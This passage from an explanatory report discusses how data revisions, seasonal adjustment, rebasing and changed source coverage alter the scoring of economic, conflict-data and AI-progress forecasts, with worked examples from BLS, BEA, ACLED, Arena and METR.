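| 1970–74 | 4.39 | 4.86 | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| 1975–79 | 4.70 | 4.28 | 4.56 | 4.31 |
| 1965–99 | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.76 | 3.74 |

Revised data made the forecasts worse in the early 1970s and better in the late 1970s. The two effects cancelled over the full period, and Croushore and Stark found no statistically significant difference overall. Stark and Croushore had not yet settled whether the five-year differences were significant, so those differences may be partly chance.

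The gap is larger one quarter ahead than four quarters ahead because an autoregression passes on only part of a revision at each step. Suppose it predicts that 30% of any unusual growth will carry over into the next quarter. If BEA revises the last known quarter up by one point, the forecast for the next quarter rises by 0.3 points, and the forecast four quarters ahead rises by less than 0.01 points (0.3⁴). Inflation is more persistent. If 90% carries over, the same revision still adds 0.66 points to the forecast four quarters ahead. In the inflation forecasts for 1975 to 1979, using revised data lowered the RMSE by 0.49 points one quarter ahead and 0.54 points four quarters ahead. The gap is therefore larger at short horizons only in series that quickly return to their average.

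The risk is greatest when someone compares a new score with a published one. Stark and Croushore invent an analyst called Frank, who reads that a model had an RMSE of 4.85 for output growth and 1.90 for inflation in 1975–79. Frank downloads the 1999 data, builds a model and gets 4.36 and 1.53. He concludes that his model is better, but then learns that the published scores came from the same model, run on the data available at the time and scored against pre-benchmark figures.

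Over the full period, the RMSE for inflation is 1.35 with Frank's method and 1.73 with the published method. Forecasts made with the data available at the time have an RMSE of 1.54 when scored against the latest figures, so about half the gap between the two methods comes from the figures used for scoring and half from the input data.

### Are revisions predictable?

The choice of release can change the expected ranking by squared error only if revisions are noise, so it matters whether a series' revisions are noise or news. Croushore's 2008 survey reports that researchers classed revisions to the US money supply and to most components of UK output as noise, and revisions to US output as news.

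One reason for the difference is that statistical agencies can choose what to publish. Croushore gives an example in which an agency's incomplete sample shows output growing by 1.2%, recent jobs and productivity data suggest 2.5%, and income data suggest 0.8%. If the agency publishes 1.2%, the later revision will correct a sampling error, so it is noise. If past experience shows that the three indicators deserve equal weight, the agency can instead publish their average, 1.5%, as its best forecast of the final figure, and any later revision is then news.

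Aruoba (2008), in *Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved*, found that revisions to the main US macroeconomic series do not average zero, are large compared with the series themselves, and can be predicted from information available on the day of the first announcement. First announcements are therefore biased, and a forecaster could in principle improve on them. This conflicts with Mankiw and Shapiro's finding that US output revisions are news, meaning that they can't be predicted at the time of the first announcement, though their sample was small.

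Predicting a revision before it happens is harder than finding a pattern in past revisions. Croushore counted only four studies up to early 2008, including Aruoba's, that had done it with information available at the time. He suggests that some of the bias visible in hindsight comes from redefinitions that no one could have foreseen. A predictable pattern can also disappear once the agency learns of it. When researchers showed that revisions to US industrial production were predictable, the Federal Reserve changed how it compiled the series, and the revisions stopped being predictable.

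### Why predictable revisions break the usual test

To decide whether one forecaster is really better than another, economists usually take the difference between the two forecasters' squared errors in each period, then divide the average difference by its standard error. If the two are equally accurate, the result follows a standard normal distribution in large samples and falls outside ±1.96 5% of the time.

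When the forecasters are statistical models, their coefficients are estimates and contain errors. If the data are not revised, those errors usually do not affect the test. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise squared error, and near that minimum a small change in the coefficients barely changes the score.

*Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data* (Clark and McCracken, 2007; journal version 2009) shows how noise in first releases can make a forecast's score sensitive to estimation error. Suppose a model predicts inflation as β times a measure of economic activity, x. It estimates β mostly from old values of x that the agency has finished revising, but it forecasts from the newest value, which still contains a measurement error w. The forecast error then includes −βw, so it is correlated with the first release of x, with a covariance of −β times the variance of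 w. With β = 0.4 and a noise variance of 0.5, the covariance is −0.2. The β that is best for revised data is therefore not the best for first releases, so small errors in estimating it change the score, an effect the usual standard error leaves out.

Clark and McCracken replace the usual variance of the average difference with

Ω = S_dd + 2[1 − ln(1 + π)/π] (F B S_dh + F B S_hh B F′)

S_dd is the usual variance, and F measures how strongly the forecast errors are correlated with the predictors. B and S_hh describe the uncertainty in the coefficients, and S_dh describes how that uncertainty covaries with the score differences. π is the number of forecasts divided by the number of observations used for the first estimate. The factor in front of the bracket is 0.21 when π is a quarter and 0.61 when π is 1, so the correction matters more in long tests that start from little data.

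If revisions are pure news, F is zero and the usual test is valid in large samples. It is also valid if the agency never revises the predictors and the evaluator scores against the final figure. The correction can be positive or negative because S_dh can be negative. In some of Clark and McCracken's examples, the two parts largely offset each other.

The problem is worse when one model is the other plus extra predictors, a comparison economists often use to test whether a new variable helps. With noisy revisions, the usual test statistic grows without limit as the sample grows, and the test favors the larger model about half the time even if the extra predictors are worthless. Clark and McCracken derive a different standard error that makes the statistic normally distributed again.

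They also simulated 10,000 tests per setting with equally accurate models, where a correct test would have a false positive rate of 5%. Even when revisions were only news, the usual test's rate was 6% to 28%, and it was highest in small samples and at long horizons. The corrected test's rate was 4% to 14%, so an evaluator who is unsure whether revisions are news or noise loses little by using it.

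The theory assumes that revisions stop after a fixed number of periods, which excludes benchmark revisions. Gonçalves, McCracken and Yao (2024), in *Bootstrapping out-of-sample predictability tests with real-time data*, keep that assumption but avoid calculating Ω. They resample the data many times, treating the newest, unrevised observations separately from the older ones, and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the results. They used this method to re-examine an earlier finding that surveys forecast US inflation better than models. The finding mostly held on real-time data, although models seemed to do better at longer horizons for the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index.

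All of this concerns models that forecasters re-estimate as new data arrive. This correction does not apply to a language model whose weights stay fixed during the test, because it has no coefficients to re-estimate. Noise in the actual value can still change the model's ranking under scores such as the WIS.

### One set of forecasts, different verdicts on bias

In 2025, Croushore tested whether economists in the Philadelphia poll made biased forecasts of corporate profits as a share of US output. He compared their current-quarter forecasts from 1971 to 2023 with four versions of the actual figures. The share ranged from about 4% to 12% over this period.

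| Actual | Average error (percentage points) | Probability of an average this large if there were no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Third release, about three months after the quarter | 0.05 | 16% |
| First annual revision | 0.20 | Below 0.1% |
| Last value before a benchmark revision | 0.20 | Below 0.1% |
| Latest available (January 2025) | 1.21 | Below 0.1% |

On the earliest of these figures the forecasters look unbiased. On the latest, they underestimated profits by more than a percentage point.

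Croushore then tested whether anyone could have used the bias to improve the forecasts. At each date, he added the average error over the previous five or ten years to the next forecast. When he measured past errors against the newest data available at each date but scored the adjusted forecasts against the third release, the RMSE rose by 39% with five-year averages and 33% with ten-year averages. This is probably because the correction added a bias that existed only in the revised figures. When he measured past errors against third releases as well, the adjusted forecasts were still 3% to 5% worse, because the bias kept changing.

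Croushore found significant improvements from the adjusted forecasts only when he scored them against the latest vintage. Adjusting with ten-year averages lowered the RMSE by about 7%, a statistically significant drop, but five-year averages gave no significant gain. The gain may mean that early profit figures are poor forecasts of later ones, a possibility Croushore leaves for future work, and it concerns only one variable. Still, it shows that an evaluator's choice of release can make a forecaster look biased and a correction look useful.

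### Forecasting the later figure

Scoring against a mature value would be unfair if forecasters could not predict revisions at all. Kuang tested whether they can, using four US inflation series: the consumer price index (CPI), the PCE price index, and the "core" version of each, which excludes food and energy. The target was the change in inflation from one three-month period to the next, as of the following year's official annual update. The test covered 134 outcomes from 2022 to 2025.

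The method starts from an existing forecast of the first release, here based on the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's running inflation estimates. It adds each past forecast error to this forecast to get a range of possible first releases. For each one, it predicts the revision from how the agency revised similar first releases in the past, adjusting for the month of the year. It then averages the results to get a distribution for the later figure. For core PCE in June 2025, for example, it combined 62 past forecast errors with 270 past revisions.

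The method can learn from months with no recorded forecast, which matters most for PCE. A typical PCE forecast could draw on 258 past revisions, but only 49 months had a forecast, a first release and a later figure. Using all the revisions cut the average score for a 90% range (its width plus a penalty for misses, as in the WIS, so lower is better) from 5.03 to 2.67 for core PCE. Most of the gain came from avoiding a few large misses, and the version with less data did better on more dates.

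Kuang also compared the method with an established statistical model that predicts successive releases jointly. The new method's average penalty over all 134 outcomes was 27% to 28% lower. When it gave more weight to recent forecast errors, its ranges were 34% to 36% narrower than the established model's and contained the outcome just as often, 124 times. However, the 134 outcomes are not independent, because neighbouring months use some of the same price data, as do the headline and core series. Only 21 outcomes are available for each PCE series.

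In June 2025, core PCE inflation was forecast to slow by 1.56 points. Assuming that forecast errors and revisions are independent, the later figure had about a 98% probability of showing a slowdown, but it showed inflation speeding up by 0.12 points. Past revisions can also mislead if the agency changes its methods. In a simulation, Kuang added 200 older revisions that were one point higher than current ones, and the average penalty rose from 4.01 to 5.02. When the older revisions followed the current pattern, the penalty fell to 3.86.

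### First release or mature value

The main arguments for scoring against the first release are that it is a single number with a publication date and that the evaluator usually has it within weeks. Speed is especially valuable when scoring AI forecasters, because developers may have replaced a model by the time a mature value arrives. The first release is also the figure that traders react to, so a forecast of it has an immediate use. Croushore adds that forecasters work with the methods in force when they make their forecasts. In 2008 BEA was considering counting research and development as investment from 2013, which would probably raise measured output. He argued that forecasters should not have adjusted their forecasts for this change.

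Supporters of scoring against a mature value reply that the first release, though quick, may be wrong in a predictable direction. Aruoba's results imply that a forecaster can improve its score by learning the pattern of the agency's early errors, without giving the user any information about the economy. Markets also react to surprises in later releases, so the first release is not the only one that matters financially.

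The main argument for scoring against a mature value is that it is usually nearer the truth. Croushore writes that revisions generally improve the data. He considers the CPI, which the statistics bureau revises only for seasonal adjustment, inferior to the PCE index, whose revisions bring in better methods, newer weights and more recent data. Policymakers also need to know what the economy is really doing. Croushore's survey cites research by Athanasios Orphanides on the 1970s, when the Federal Reserve relied on poor estimates of how far output was below its potential and kept monetary policy much too loose. Scoring against those early estimates would have rewarded forecasts that matched them, even though such forecasts would have made the mistake worse.

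Supporters of the first release can reply that a mature figure is not necessarily more accurate. The 1977 growth figure was further from its eventual value after 15 months than on the day of its release. Later figures also include more redefinitions, so the score begins to measure whether a forecaster guessed what statisticians would later decide to count. Croushore advises using an early release or the last vintage before a benchmark revision.

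The disagreement matters most where revisions are predictable. If revisions are news, both choices give the same expected ranking by squared error, but scoring against a mature value adds variation that no forecaster could have predicted, which in principle makes the test less precise. If they are noise, the two choices reward different abilities, and the evaluator has to decide whether the forecasts are for people who will act on the announcement or those who need to know the state of the economy.

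The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* reports the poll's errors against several vintages, with data files that pair each forecast with the realised value. It also reports the errors of simple baselines, such as a forecast of no change. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts*, explains that the baseline models use only the data vintages that the economists in the poll would have had. Readers can check whether a claim about the forecasters' accuracy holds for more than one actual. A contest that has to name a winner, however, needs to fix one actual before the forecasts come in.

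## Seasonal adjustment

A published figure can change even when nobody corrects the data behind it. Statistical agencies estimate the regular yearly pattern in most headline monthly figures and remove it, then re-estimate it as more data arrive. This adjustment can be far larger than the change that remains. According to FRED Blog's *Revisions to BLS employment data* (2025), the raw count of US jobs fell by more than 1 million in July 2025, while the seasonally adjusted count rose by 73,000. The answer to a question about whether seasonally adjusted payrolls grew that month therefore depended on whether raw payrolls fell by less than usual for July.

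### How the adjustment works

BLS adjusts consumer prices and the unemployment rate with X-13ARIMA-SEATS, a program that the US Census Bureau maintains. The Census Bureau, in *X-13ARIMA-SEATS Seasonal Adjustment Program*, describes how it splits a series into three parts. The trend-cycle C is the underlying level, estimated from the surrounding year or two. The seasonal part S is whatever recurs at the same time each year with a similar size. The irregular part I is everything else, such as strikes, unusual weather and sampling error. For most growing series the parts multiply:

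original value = C × S × I

The adjusted value is the original value divided by the seasonal factor, S. If a January figure is 100,000 and January's factor is 0.80, the adjusted figure is 125,000.

The trend and the seasonal swings each make the other hard to measure, so X-11, one of the program's two methods, estimates both in repeated passes. It first estimates a rough trend with a moving average, divides the data by it, and averages the results for each calendar month over several years to get rough seasonal factors. Dividing the original data by these factors gives a cleaner series, which yields a better trend and then better factors. The other method, SEATS, derives its averages from a statistical model of the series being adjusted.

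These averages use data from later years as well as earlier ones. One standard choice is a 3-by-5 moving average, a three-year average of five-year averages. For January 2015, it gives a weight of 3/15 each to the Januaries of 2014, 2015 and 2016, 2/15 each to those of 2013 and 2017, and 1/15 each to those of 2012 and 2018. Years after 2015 therefore make up 40% of the weight in the final factor.

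In early 2015 those later values do not exist, so the program uses forecasts instead. According to *Seasonal Adjustment Methodology for National Labor Force Statistics* (Tiller, Evans and Monsell), BLS extends its series by 24 months or more and uses shorter, asymmetric averages where it still lacks data. As real figures replace the forecasts, the factor changes, and it can take up to five years to settle. *New Capabilities and Methods of the X-12-ARIMA Seasonal-Adjustment Program* (Findley, Monsell, Bell and colleagues, 1998) cites evidence that the forecasts make these revisions smaller on average.

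Suppose the program forecast that January 2016 would be 2% above trend, and it turns out to be 3% above. With a weight of 3/15, this difference alone raises the January 2015 factor by 0.002 and lowers the adjusted figure for January 2015 by about 0.2%, even though the raw figure has not changed.

Seasonal adjustment also depends on choices statisticians make. They may estimate and remove the effect of unusual events before calculating the seasonal factors, as BLS did for 57 consumer price series in its 2026 update. They also choose whether to treat the seasonal effect as a multiple of the underlying level or as an amount added to it. A multiplicative factor of 1.05 removes about 9,500 from 200,000 claims for unemployment benefits. If claims jump tenfold, it removes about 95,000, although the seasonal effect may not have grown. For this reason, BLS switched most of its household survey series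 to the additive form during the pandemic.

### A flip with no change in the data

Suppose a price index goes from 300.0 to 301.5, a raw rise of 0.5%. The first month's seasonal factor is 1.000, and the agency later changes the second month's factor from 1.002 to 1.003.

| Second month's factor | Adjusted index | Monthly change | Change as published | "At least 0.3%?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.002 | 300.898 | 0.299% | 0.3% | Yes |
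| 1.003 | 300.598 | 0.199% | 0.2% | No |

A change of 0.001 in a seasonal factor moves the monthly change in a price index by about 0.1 percentage points, whatever the size of the index, and US monthly inflation is usually only a few tenths of a point. Payrolls are even more sensitive. With about 159.5 million jobs, a change of 0.0003 in the overall factor shifts the total by about 48,000 jobs, nearly as much as the average gap between first and third estimates.

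The example also depends on rounding, because 0.299% is at least 0.3% only when rounded. AgWeb's *CPI Revisions Show Prices Rose Less Than Expected in December* gives a real case with the opposite result. New seasonal factors raised core inflation for November 2023 from 0.285% to 0.308%. Both round to 0.3%, so the answer to the same question would have stayed yes on published figures but changed from no to yes on unrounded ones.

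### When agencies revise their factors

The schedules differ a good deal between US series.

| Series | When BLS re-estimates the factors | Which published figures change |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices, unadjusted | Not applicable | Normally none |
| Consumer prices, adjusted | Every February | The previous five years |
| Payrolls | Every month | The two previous months, and five years at the annual benchmark |
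| Unemployment rate | Every month | None until the end of the year, then five years |
| Weekly jobless claims | Once a year | About five years |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats the main unadjusted consumer price indexes as final when it publishes them, according to its release for October 2026, *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The exception is the chained index, which allows for shoppers switching between goods and goes through three quarterly revisions. Seasonally adjusted indexes can change for up to five years. The agency's latest update, which it describes in *Seasonal Adjustment in the CPI* (2026), came on 13 February 2026 and covered January 2021 to December 2025. On this schedule, the adjusted rise for October 2026 could change every February from 2027 to 2031.

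BLS has recalculated its payroll seasonal factors every month since June 2003, using all data up to the newest month. It applies the new factors only to that month and the two before it, which creates what Loya, in *Examining the Impact of Updating More Months*, calls a seam effect. In a December report, for example, September's level uses the new factors while August's keeps the ones from a month earlier. The third estimate of September's job growth subtracts August's level from September's, so it contains a small error caused only by the publishing routine. In Loya's simulation, updating 61 months at a time moved the seam five years back but made the published history more variable and the dates of peaks and troughs more likely to shift.

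For the unemployment rate, BLS instead recalculates past seasonally adjusted figures every month but waits until the end of the year to publish them, because frequent revisions can confuse users and the raw survey data normally do not change. The agency found that monthly revisions would have changed the overall rate in only two months between January 2001 and November 2002, by 0.1 percentage points each time.

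### How large the changes are

Revisions to seasonally adjusted inflation are usually small, but monthly inflation is often close to a question's threshold. The February 2023 update to the seasonal factors changed December 2022 from a 0.1% fall in prices to a 0.1% rise (investingLive, *US December CPI revised to +0.1% m/m from -0.1%*, 2023), so the answer to "Did prices fall in December?" went from yes to no. Sheehan found in *Annual CPI revisions show inflation slightly higher at year-end 2022* that the update raised inflation in each of the last three months of 2022, though most revisions were small and offset each other. According to Continuum Economics' *U.S. Annual CPI Revisions Leave Picture Looking Little Changed*, the next year's update lowered inflation for August and December 2023 by 0.1 points and raised it for October and November by 0.1, changing a third of the year's headline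 figures.

Updates to the seasonal factors roughly cancel over a full year, because they only move price rises between months. They are therefore less likely to distort a ranking than a payroll benchmark revision, which shifts every month in the same direction. A forecaster whose predictions tend to be high will gain from the updates in some months and lose in others. These gains and losses are less likely to cancel in a contest that covers only a few months, such as the last quarter of 2022.

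Payroll revisions combine late survey replies with new seasonal factors, and comparing adjusted with unadjusted revisions separates the two. The FRED Blog did this for the downward revision of 258,000 jobs for May and June 2025, and attributed 182,000 to the raw data and 76,000, or 29%, to the factors. *Revisions in Payroll Data* (Maxfield, 2025) makes the same comparison for late 2024. Between the first and second estimates, October's job growth was revised up by 24,000 adjusted and 25,000 unadjusted, so late replies explain all of the change. Between the second and third estimates, September's was revised up by 32,000 adjusted but only 3,000 unadjusted, so 29,000 came from the factors.

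Horrigan, who worked at BLS for 33 years, writes in *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning* (2025) that the change from the second payroll estimate to the third generally comes mostly from seasonal adjustment, because few employers reply after the second estimate. An evaluator who waits for the third estimate instead of using the second is therefore mostly waiting for a better seasonal adjustment.

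Weekly jobless claims, the number of people who newly apply for unemployment benefits, are the most extreme case. On 4 December 2025, the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2025) reported 191,000 claims for the week ending 29 November, the lowest figure since September 2022. *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026) still put the figure at 192,000 on 12 March. A week later, after the yearly update of the seasonal factors, the department revised it to 216,000.

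The raw count in the first report was 197,221, which implies a seasonal factor of about 1.03. That means slightly more people than usual were expected to apply that week, which included Thanksgiving. If the raw count stayed about the same, the new factor is just over 0.9, which means fewer people than usual were expected to apply.

The two March reports have 53 weeks in common, and the figure differs in 36 of them. The average absolute change is about 1,600 claims, or about 1,150 without the Thanksgiving week. The department also updates the raw counts at this time, so a small part of the difference may not come from the seasonal factors. The old table has two weeks with claims below 200,000 and the new one has none, so a question about whether claims would fall below 200,000 in any week of that period would have a different answer depending on the table used.

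### Seasonality that survives the adjustment

Agencies test adjusted series for any remaining yearly pattern, but the tests can miss one, particularly in a total built from many separately adjusted parts. US GDP growth is the best-known case. Rudebusch, Wilson and Mahedy (2015), in *The Puzzle of Weak First-Quarter GDP Growth*, found that official figures had understated first-quarter growth fairly consistently, and that a second round of seasonal adjustment gave a much higher estimate of growth in early 2015. BEA began revising its methods that year, in three phases, and finished in July 2018. The Cleveland Fed (2019) found that the pattern remained, with growth still appearing too slow in first quarters and too fast in second quarters. FXStreet's *US GDP* puts the average effect at −0.6 points in the first quarter and +0.5 in the second.

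An average seasonal effect does not explain any single weak quarter. When growth slowed from 2.3% in late 2016 to 1.2% in early 2017, several commentators blamed residual seasonality. Lengermann, Morin and colleagues (2017), in *Another Look at Residual Seasonality in GDP*, argued that this was unlikely to be the main reason.

An AI forecaster that has learned this pattern can lower its first-quarter forecasts by 0.6 points and score better on the official figures. The gain is modest, because removing a bias of 0.6 lowers the mean squared error by 0.36, compared with a total of about 13 for the simple autoregression that Stark and Croushore tested. If BEA later removes the pattern from past quarters, the lowered forecasts will look too low on the revised figures.

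### What this means for AI forecasters

An adjusted series downloaded today contains factors that the agency estimated from later data, and this leakage can make backtest results look too good. In the earlier example, a surprisingly strong January 2016 lowers the adjusted figure for January 2015. If a tester gives a time-series model today's adjusted history up to December 2015 and asks it to forecast January 2016, the slightly low figure for January 2015 already reflects the answer. A model trained on many adjusted series could learn to use this information, which a forecaster in 2015 did not have.

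Testers can avoid this by using archived vintages. For consumer prices, they can also run the adjustment program on the raw data up to the forecast date, because the unadjusted indexes are not revised, though the result will not include the special corrections that BLS staff would have made by hand.

Forecasting a seasonally adjusted monthly change means predicting both the raw change and the factor that the agency will apply to it. In October 2026, consumer prices rose by 0.2% before adjustment and 0.4% after it. Gasoline prices fell by 0.7% before adjustment but rose by 1.0% after it, because they usually fall by more in October. A forecaster that tracked pump prices perfectly but ignored the adjustment would have wrongly answered no to "Will the gasoline index rise in October?"

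How hard the seasonal factor is to predict depends on the series. For consumer prices that BLS adjusts directly, it applies the previous year's factors, so an agent with web access can look them up. The all-items index has no factor until BLS adds up the adjusted components, though a careful forecaster can do most of that sum in advance. For payrolls, BLS calculates new factors with each release. When it introduced this method, it noted that it could publish its model settings beforehand so that others could repeat the calculation. An agent that can run that calculation has an advantage over a language model that answers from text alone, and the advantage has little to do with understanding the labor market.

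### Four remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to ask about unadjusted values. BLS advises against using adjusted data in contracts that tie wages or pensions to inflation, because it revises the adjusted series for five years. A forecasting question also needs a number that will not change. However, raw series swing so predictably that some questions become trivial. For example, the usual seasonal pattern was enough to predict that raw payrolls would fall in July 2025. An evaluator should therefore measure skill against a baseline that includes the seasonal pattern, such as the same month's change a year earlier. Using unadjusted values also does little to avoid payroll revisions, because 71% of the downward revision to May and June 2025 was in the raw data.

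*Twelve-month changes* compare a month with the same month a year earlier, so most of the seasonal pattern cancels. BLS calculates them from unadjusted prices, so the seasonal factor updates of 2023 and 2024 did not change them. When only the newest month is unpublished, forecasting the twelve-month change is equivalent to forecasting the unadjusted monthly change, because the forecaster can look up every earlier index. A baseline that ignores those published months will make any competent forecaster look skilled. Holidays that move can also distort the comparison, as when Easter falls in March one year and April the next and some spending moves with it.

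A missing month of data can make a question about a twelve-month change unanswerable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collected no survey prices for October 2025 because government funding had lapsed, so in November 2026 it could not publish a twelve-month inflation rate for October. The gap also affected seasonally adjusted data, because BLS had to fill in the missing month with unusual methods to calculate its 2026 seasonal factors.

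Another option is to fix the seasonal factors in advance, as is already done for weekly unemployment claims. The Bureau of Labor Statistics supplies a set of factors once a year, as it explains in *Seasonal Adjustment for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims*, and the Department of Labor applies them to each week's raw count. Forecasters then only have to predict the raw count, and anyone can check the result. During the 2025 government shutdown, when the department stopped publishing its weekly report, Nevada Workforce's *Unemployment Insurance Claims Replication* showed how to rebuild the national figures from state data and the published factors.

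Seasonal factors fixed in advance are less accurate, and they made the Thanksgiving week look like the best in three years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concurrent Seasonal Adjustment for Industry Employment Statistics* measured the loss of accuracy for payrolls. From March 1998 to March 2001, the average revision to monthly job growth, from the first estimate to the benchmarked figure, was 77,973 jobs with factors projected six months ahead. With factors recalculated every month it was 64,973, or 17% less, and in retail trade the reduction was 32%. Less accurate factors do not make a contest unfair if every forecaster can see them, but they make the winning forecasts less useful to someone who wants to know about the economy.

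The last option is to score against the first adjusted release. It has the usual advantages of a first release, and later factor updates cannot change the score. However, any error in the first seasonal factor stays in the score permanently, and forecasters still have to predict the factor when the agency does not publish it beforehand.

The best figure to score against depends on the series. For consumer prices, the unadjusted index has few drawbacks and is normally final on the day BLS publishes it. For weekly claims, the first adjusted release works well because the seasonal factors are already public. No option is ideal for payrolls, because the raw count and the factors both change. The first adjusted release is probably the most practical for them, provided that thresholds are far enough from the expected figure that a small change in a factor would not determine the outcome.

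## Redefined, rebased and discontinued measures

Late survey replies and new seasonal factors improve the estimate of the same quantity, but sometimes a publisher changes the quantity being measured. In January 2024, China's National Bureau of Statistics reported that urban unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 was 14.9% in December 2023, compared with 21.3% in June 2023. In between, the bureau had stopped publishing the rate and changed its definition to exclude students. Some of the fall may be real, but outsiders can't tell how much because the bureau did not publish a December figure under the old definition or a June figure under the new one.

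The damage from redefining, rebasing or discontinuing a measure depends on the type of forecasting question. A level question asks what a figure will be, a change question asks how far it will move from an earlier period, and a threshold question asks whether it will pass a stated number.

| What changes | Level question | Change question | Threshold question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | All values shift by about the same factor | Almost no effect if both figures use the new base | Wrong unless someone rescales the threshold |
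| Coverage or categories | Values jump by an amount that is often unknown | Wrong if the two periods have different coverage | Can flip although nothing happened |
| Source or statistical model | Each value shifts by a different amount | Can grow, shrink or change sign | Can flip, mostly near the threshold |
| The measure stops | No answer | No answer for any comparison that needs the missing period | No answer, unless a successor decides it |

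### Output, unemployment and a missing month

In September 2023 BEA moved its base year from 2012 to 2017, which changed its figures for US output, reported in billions of dollars at annual rates.

| Quarter | In 2012 prices | In 2017 prices |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 20,283 | 22,112 |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 20,386 | 22,225 |

Rebasing raised all the values by about 9% but left growth at about 2% a year. The answer to "Will second-quarter output exceed 22 trillion dollars?" therefore changed from no to yes.

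A change in coverage is harder to undo, because it adds or removes part of what the figure counts. In July 2013 BEA began counting research and development as investment, the change it had been considering in 2008. This and other revisions raised estimated output for 2012 by 3.6%. BEA recalculated earlier decades in the same way, so growth rates changed much less than levels.

China's bureau did not recalculate the rates for earlier months. Suppose that 213 of every 1,000 young people in the workforce are unemployed and that 100 of those are students looking for work. Leaving the students out lowers the rate from 21.3% to 12.6% (113 of 900), even though no one has found a job. A forecaster who expected the job market to stay the same would answer no to a question on whether the rate would fall below 20%, and would be scored as wrong.

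The US government shutdown of October and November 2025 left a gap in the data rather than a break in the series. October has no survey prices, and it has no unemployment rate because BLS did not survey households that month. BLS could still publish October payrolls, though later than usual, because employers keep records. Without October prices, BLS cannot calculate the twelve-month rates that depend on them, or a monthly change for October or November. It collected prices in November but could report only a two-month change from September, of 0.2%. A question about whether prices rose by at least 0.2% in November alone therefore has no answer.

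### Conflict counts and their sources

ACLED records political violence and protest around the world, and some AI benchmarks take their outcomes from its data. It builds its counts from news media, local networks and partner organisations, so the count drops when a source disappears, even if violence has not fallen.

One source for Cameroon's Far North region supplied about 18% of the country's data. Its reports are missing for April and August 2025 and for every month from October 2025. Suppose that violence stays constant and that ACLED would record 200 events a month with the source. The count then falls from 200 in September 2025 to 164 in October, so a question on whether violence fell by at least 10% resolves to yes. Violence would have to rise by 22% for the count to stay level. It would have to almost triple in Benin, where ACLED lost a partner behind about 65% of events in June 2025.

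Comparing the same month in two years does not always help. Cameroon's figures include the source for October 2024 but not October 2025, and for September 2025 but not September 2026. From 2026 onwards, when August or October is compared with the same month a year earlier, both figures lack the source.

New sources can also raise counts. A local network in Somalia raised the number of recorded weekly events by about 50% from June 2025, and ACLED does not have the network's data for earlier months. Other new data covers past years as well. In June 2025 ACLED added 13,802 events and at least 24,000 deaths to its record of the war in Ukraine, going back to February 2022. In November 2024 one new source for Myanmar added more than 15,000 events and 13,000 deaths, going back to January 2018. These backfilled additions are like very large ordinary revisions, because they change old answers but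 keep each series comparable over time. Somalia's series has a break in June 2025 that remains in later downloads.

Some of the drop in recent months is due to delayed data. ACLED receives data from one Brazilian partner, Fogo Cruzado, one to three months late, which leaves the newest months about 95 events short. An evaluator who resolves a question on Brazil in the week after a month ends will therefore tend to count too few events.

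ACLED also recodes events already in its dataset. One correction in its log aligned the coding for Brazil with its global method, which lowered the number of recorded armed clashes. Such a recoding could change the answer to a question on clashes in Brazil even if the total number of events stays the same.

### Measures of AI progress

Forecasters also predict how fast AI will improve, using measures that are newer and change more often than national accounts. Three of these measures have changed repeatedly since 2024.

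Arena, formerly LMSYS Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. It fits a score to each model so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. In August 2024, LMSYS added an option called style control, which estimates how much voters favour long answers, headers, bold text and lists, and removes that effect from the scores (LMSYS, 2024). On difficult prompts, the option moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up into a tie for first place and Llama-3.1-405B up to third.

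By late 2025, style control was on by default on the main text leaderboard. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December* reproduces Polymarket's rules for a market on the top company at the end of December, which specify the default with style control on. The rules in Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year* specify the same site with style control unchecked, and count a first place at any time up to the end of December. The two markets could therefore correctly resolve to different companies.

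Arena also changed its rank column, in October 2025 or later. The old column showed the best rank that a model's margin of error allowed. Suppose a new model scores 1,400, give or take 30, and three older ones each score 1,425, give or take 5. The old column would rank the new model first, because its highest plausible score, 1,430, is above the others' lowest, 1,420. The new column would rank it fourth and show the range of possible ranks alongside.

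Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists many smaller changes. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to frequent pairings. In August 2025 it switched its search leaderboard back to scores without style control, because style affects votes on search answers differently. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new kind of session, including those collected since March, which shifted some existing scores.

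In October 2026 Arena redefined one of its scores for agents. The old score measured how many turns a model took to recover from a failed command, and the new one measures how often a model's commands fail. A model that fails 20 of 100 commands but recovers in one turn used to score better than a model that fails one and needs three turns to recover, and now it scores worse.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes estimates of their *time horizons*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model has a given chance (usually 50%) of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published on 29 January 2026, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, moved the tests to different software and changed the estimates.

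| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | New divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

The new values generally lie within the old margins of error, as METR points out, but the trend changed more noticeably. Values for the oldest models fell and those for the newest rose, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. This raises the implied growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

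On 3 March 2026 METR changed the figures again, this time to correct a mistake. It fits a curve to each model's results,

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

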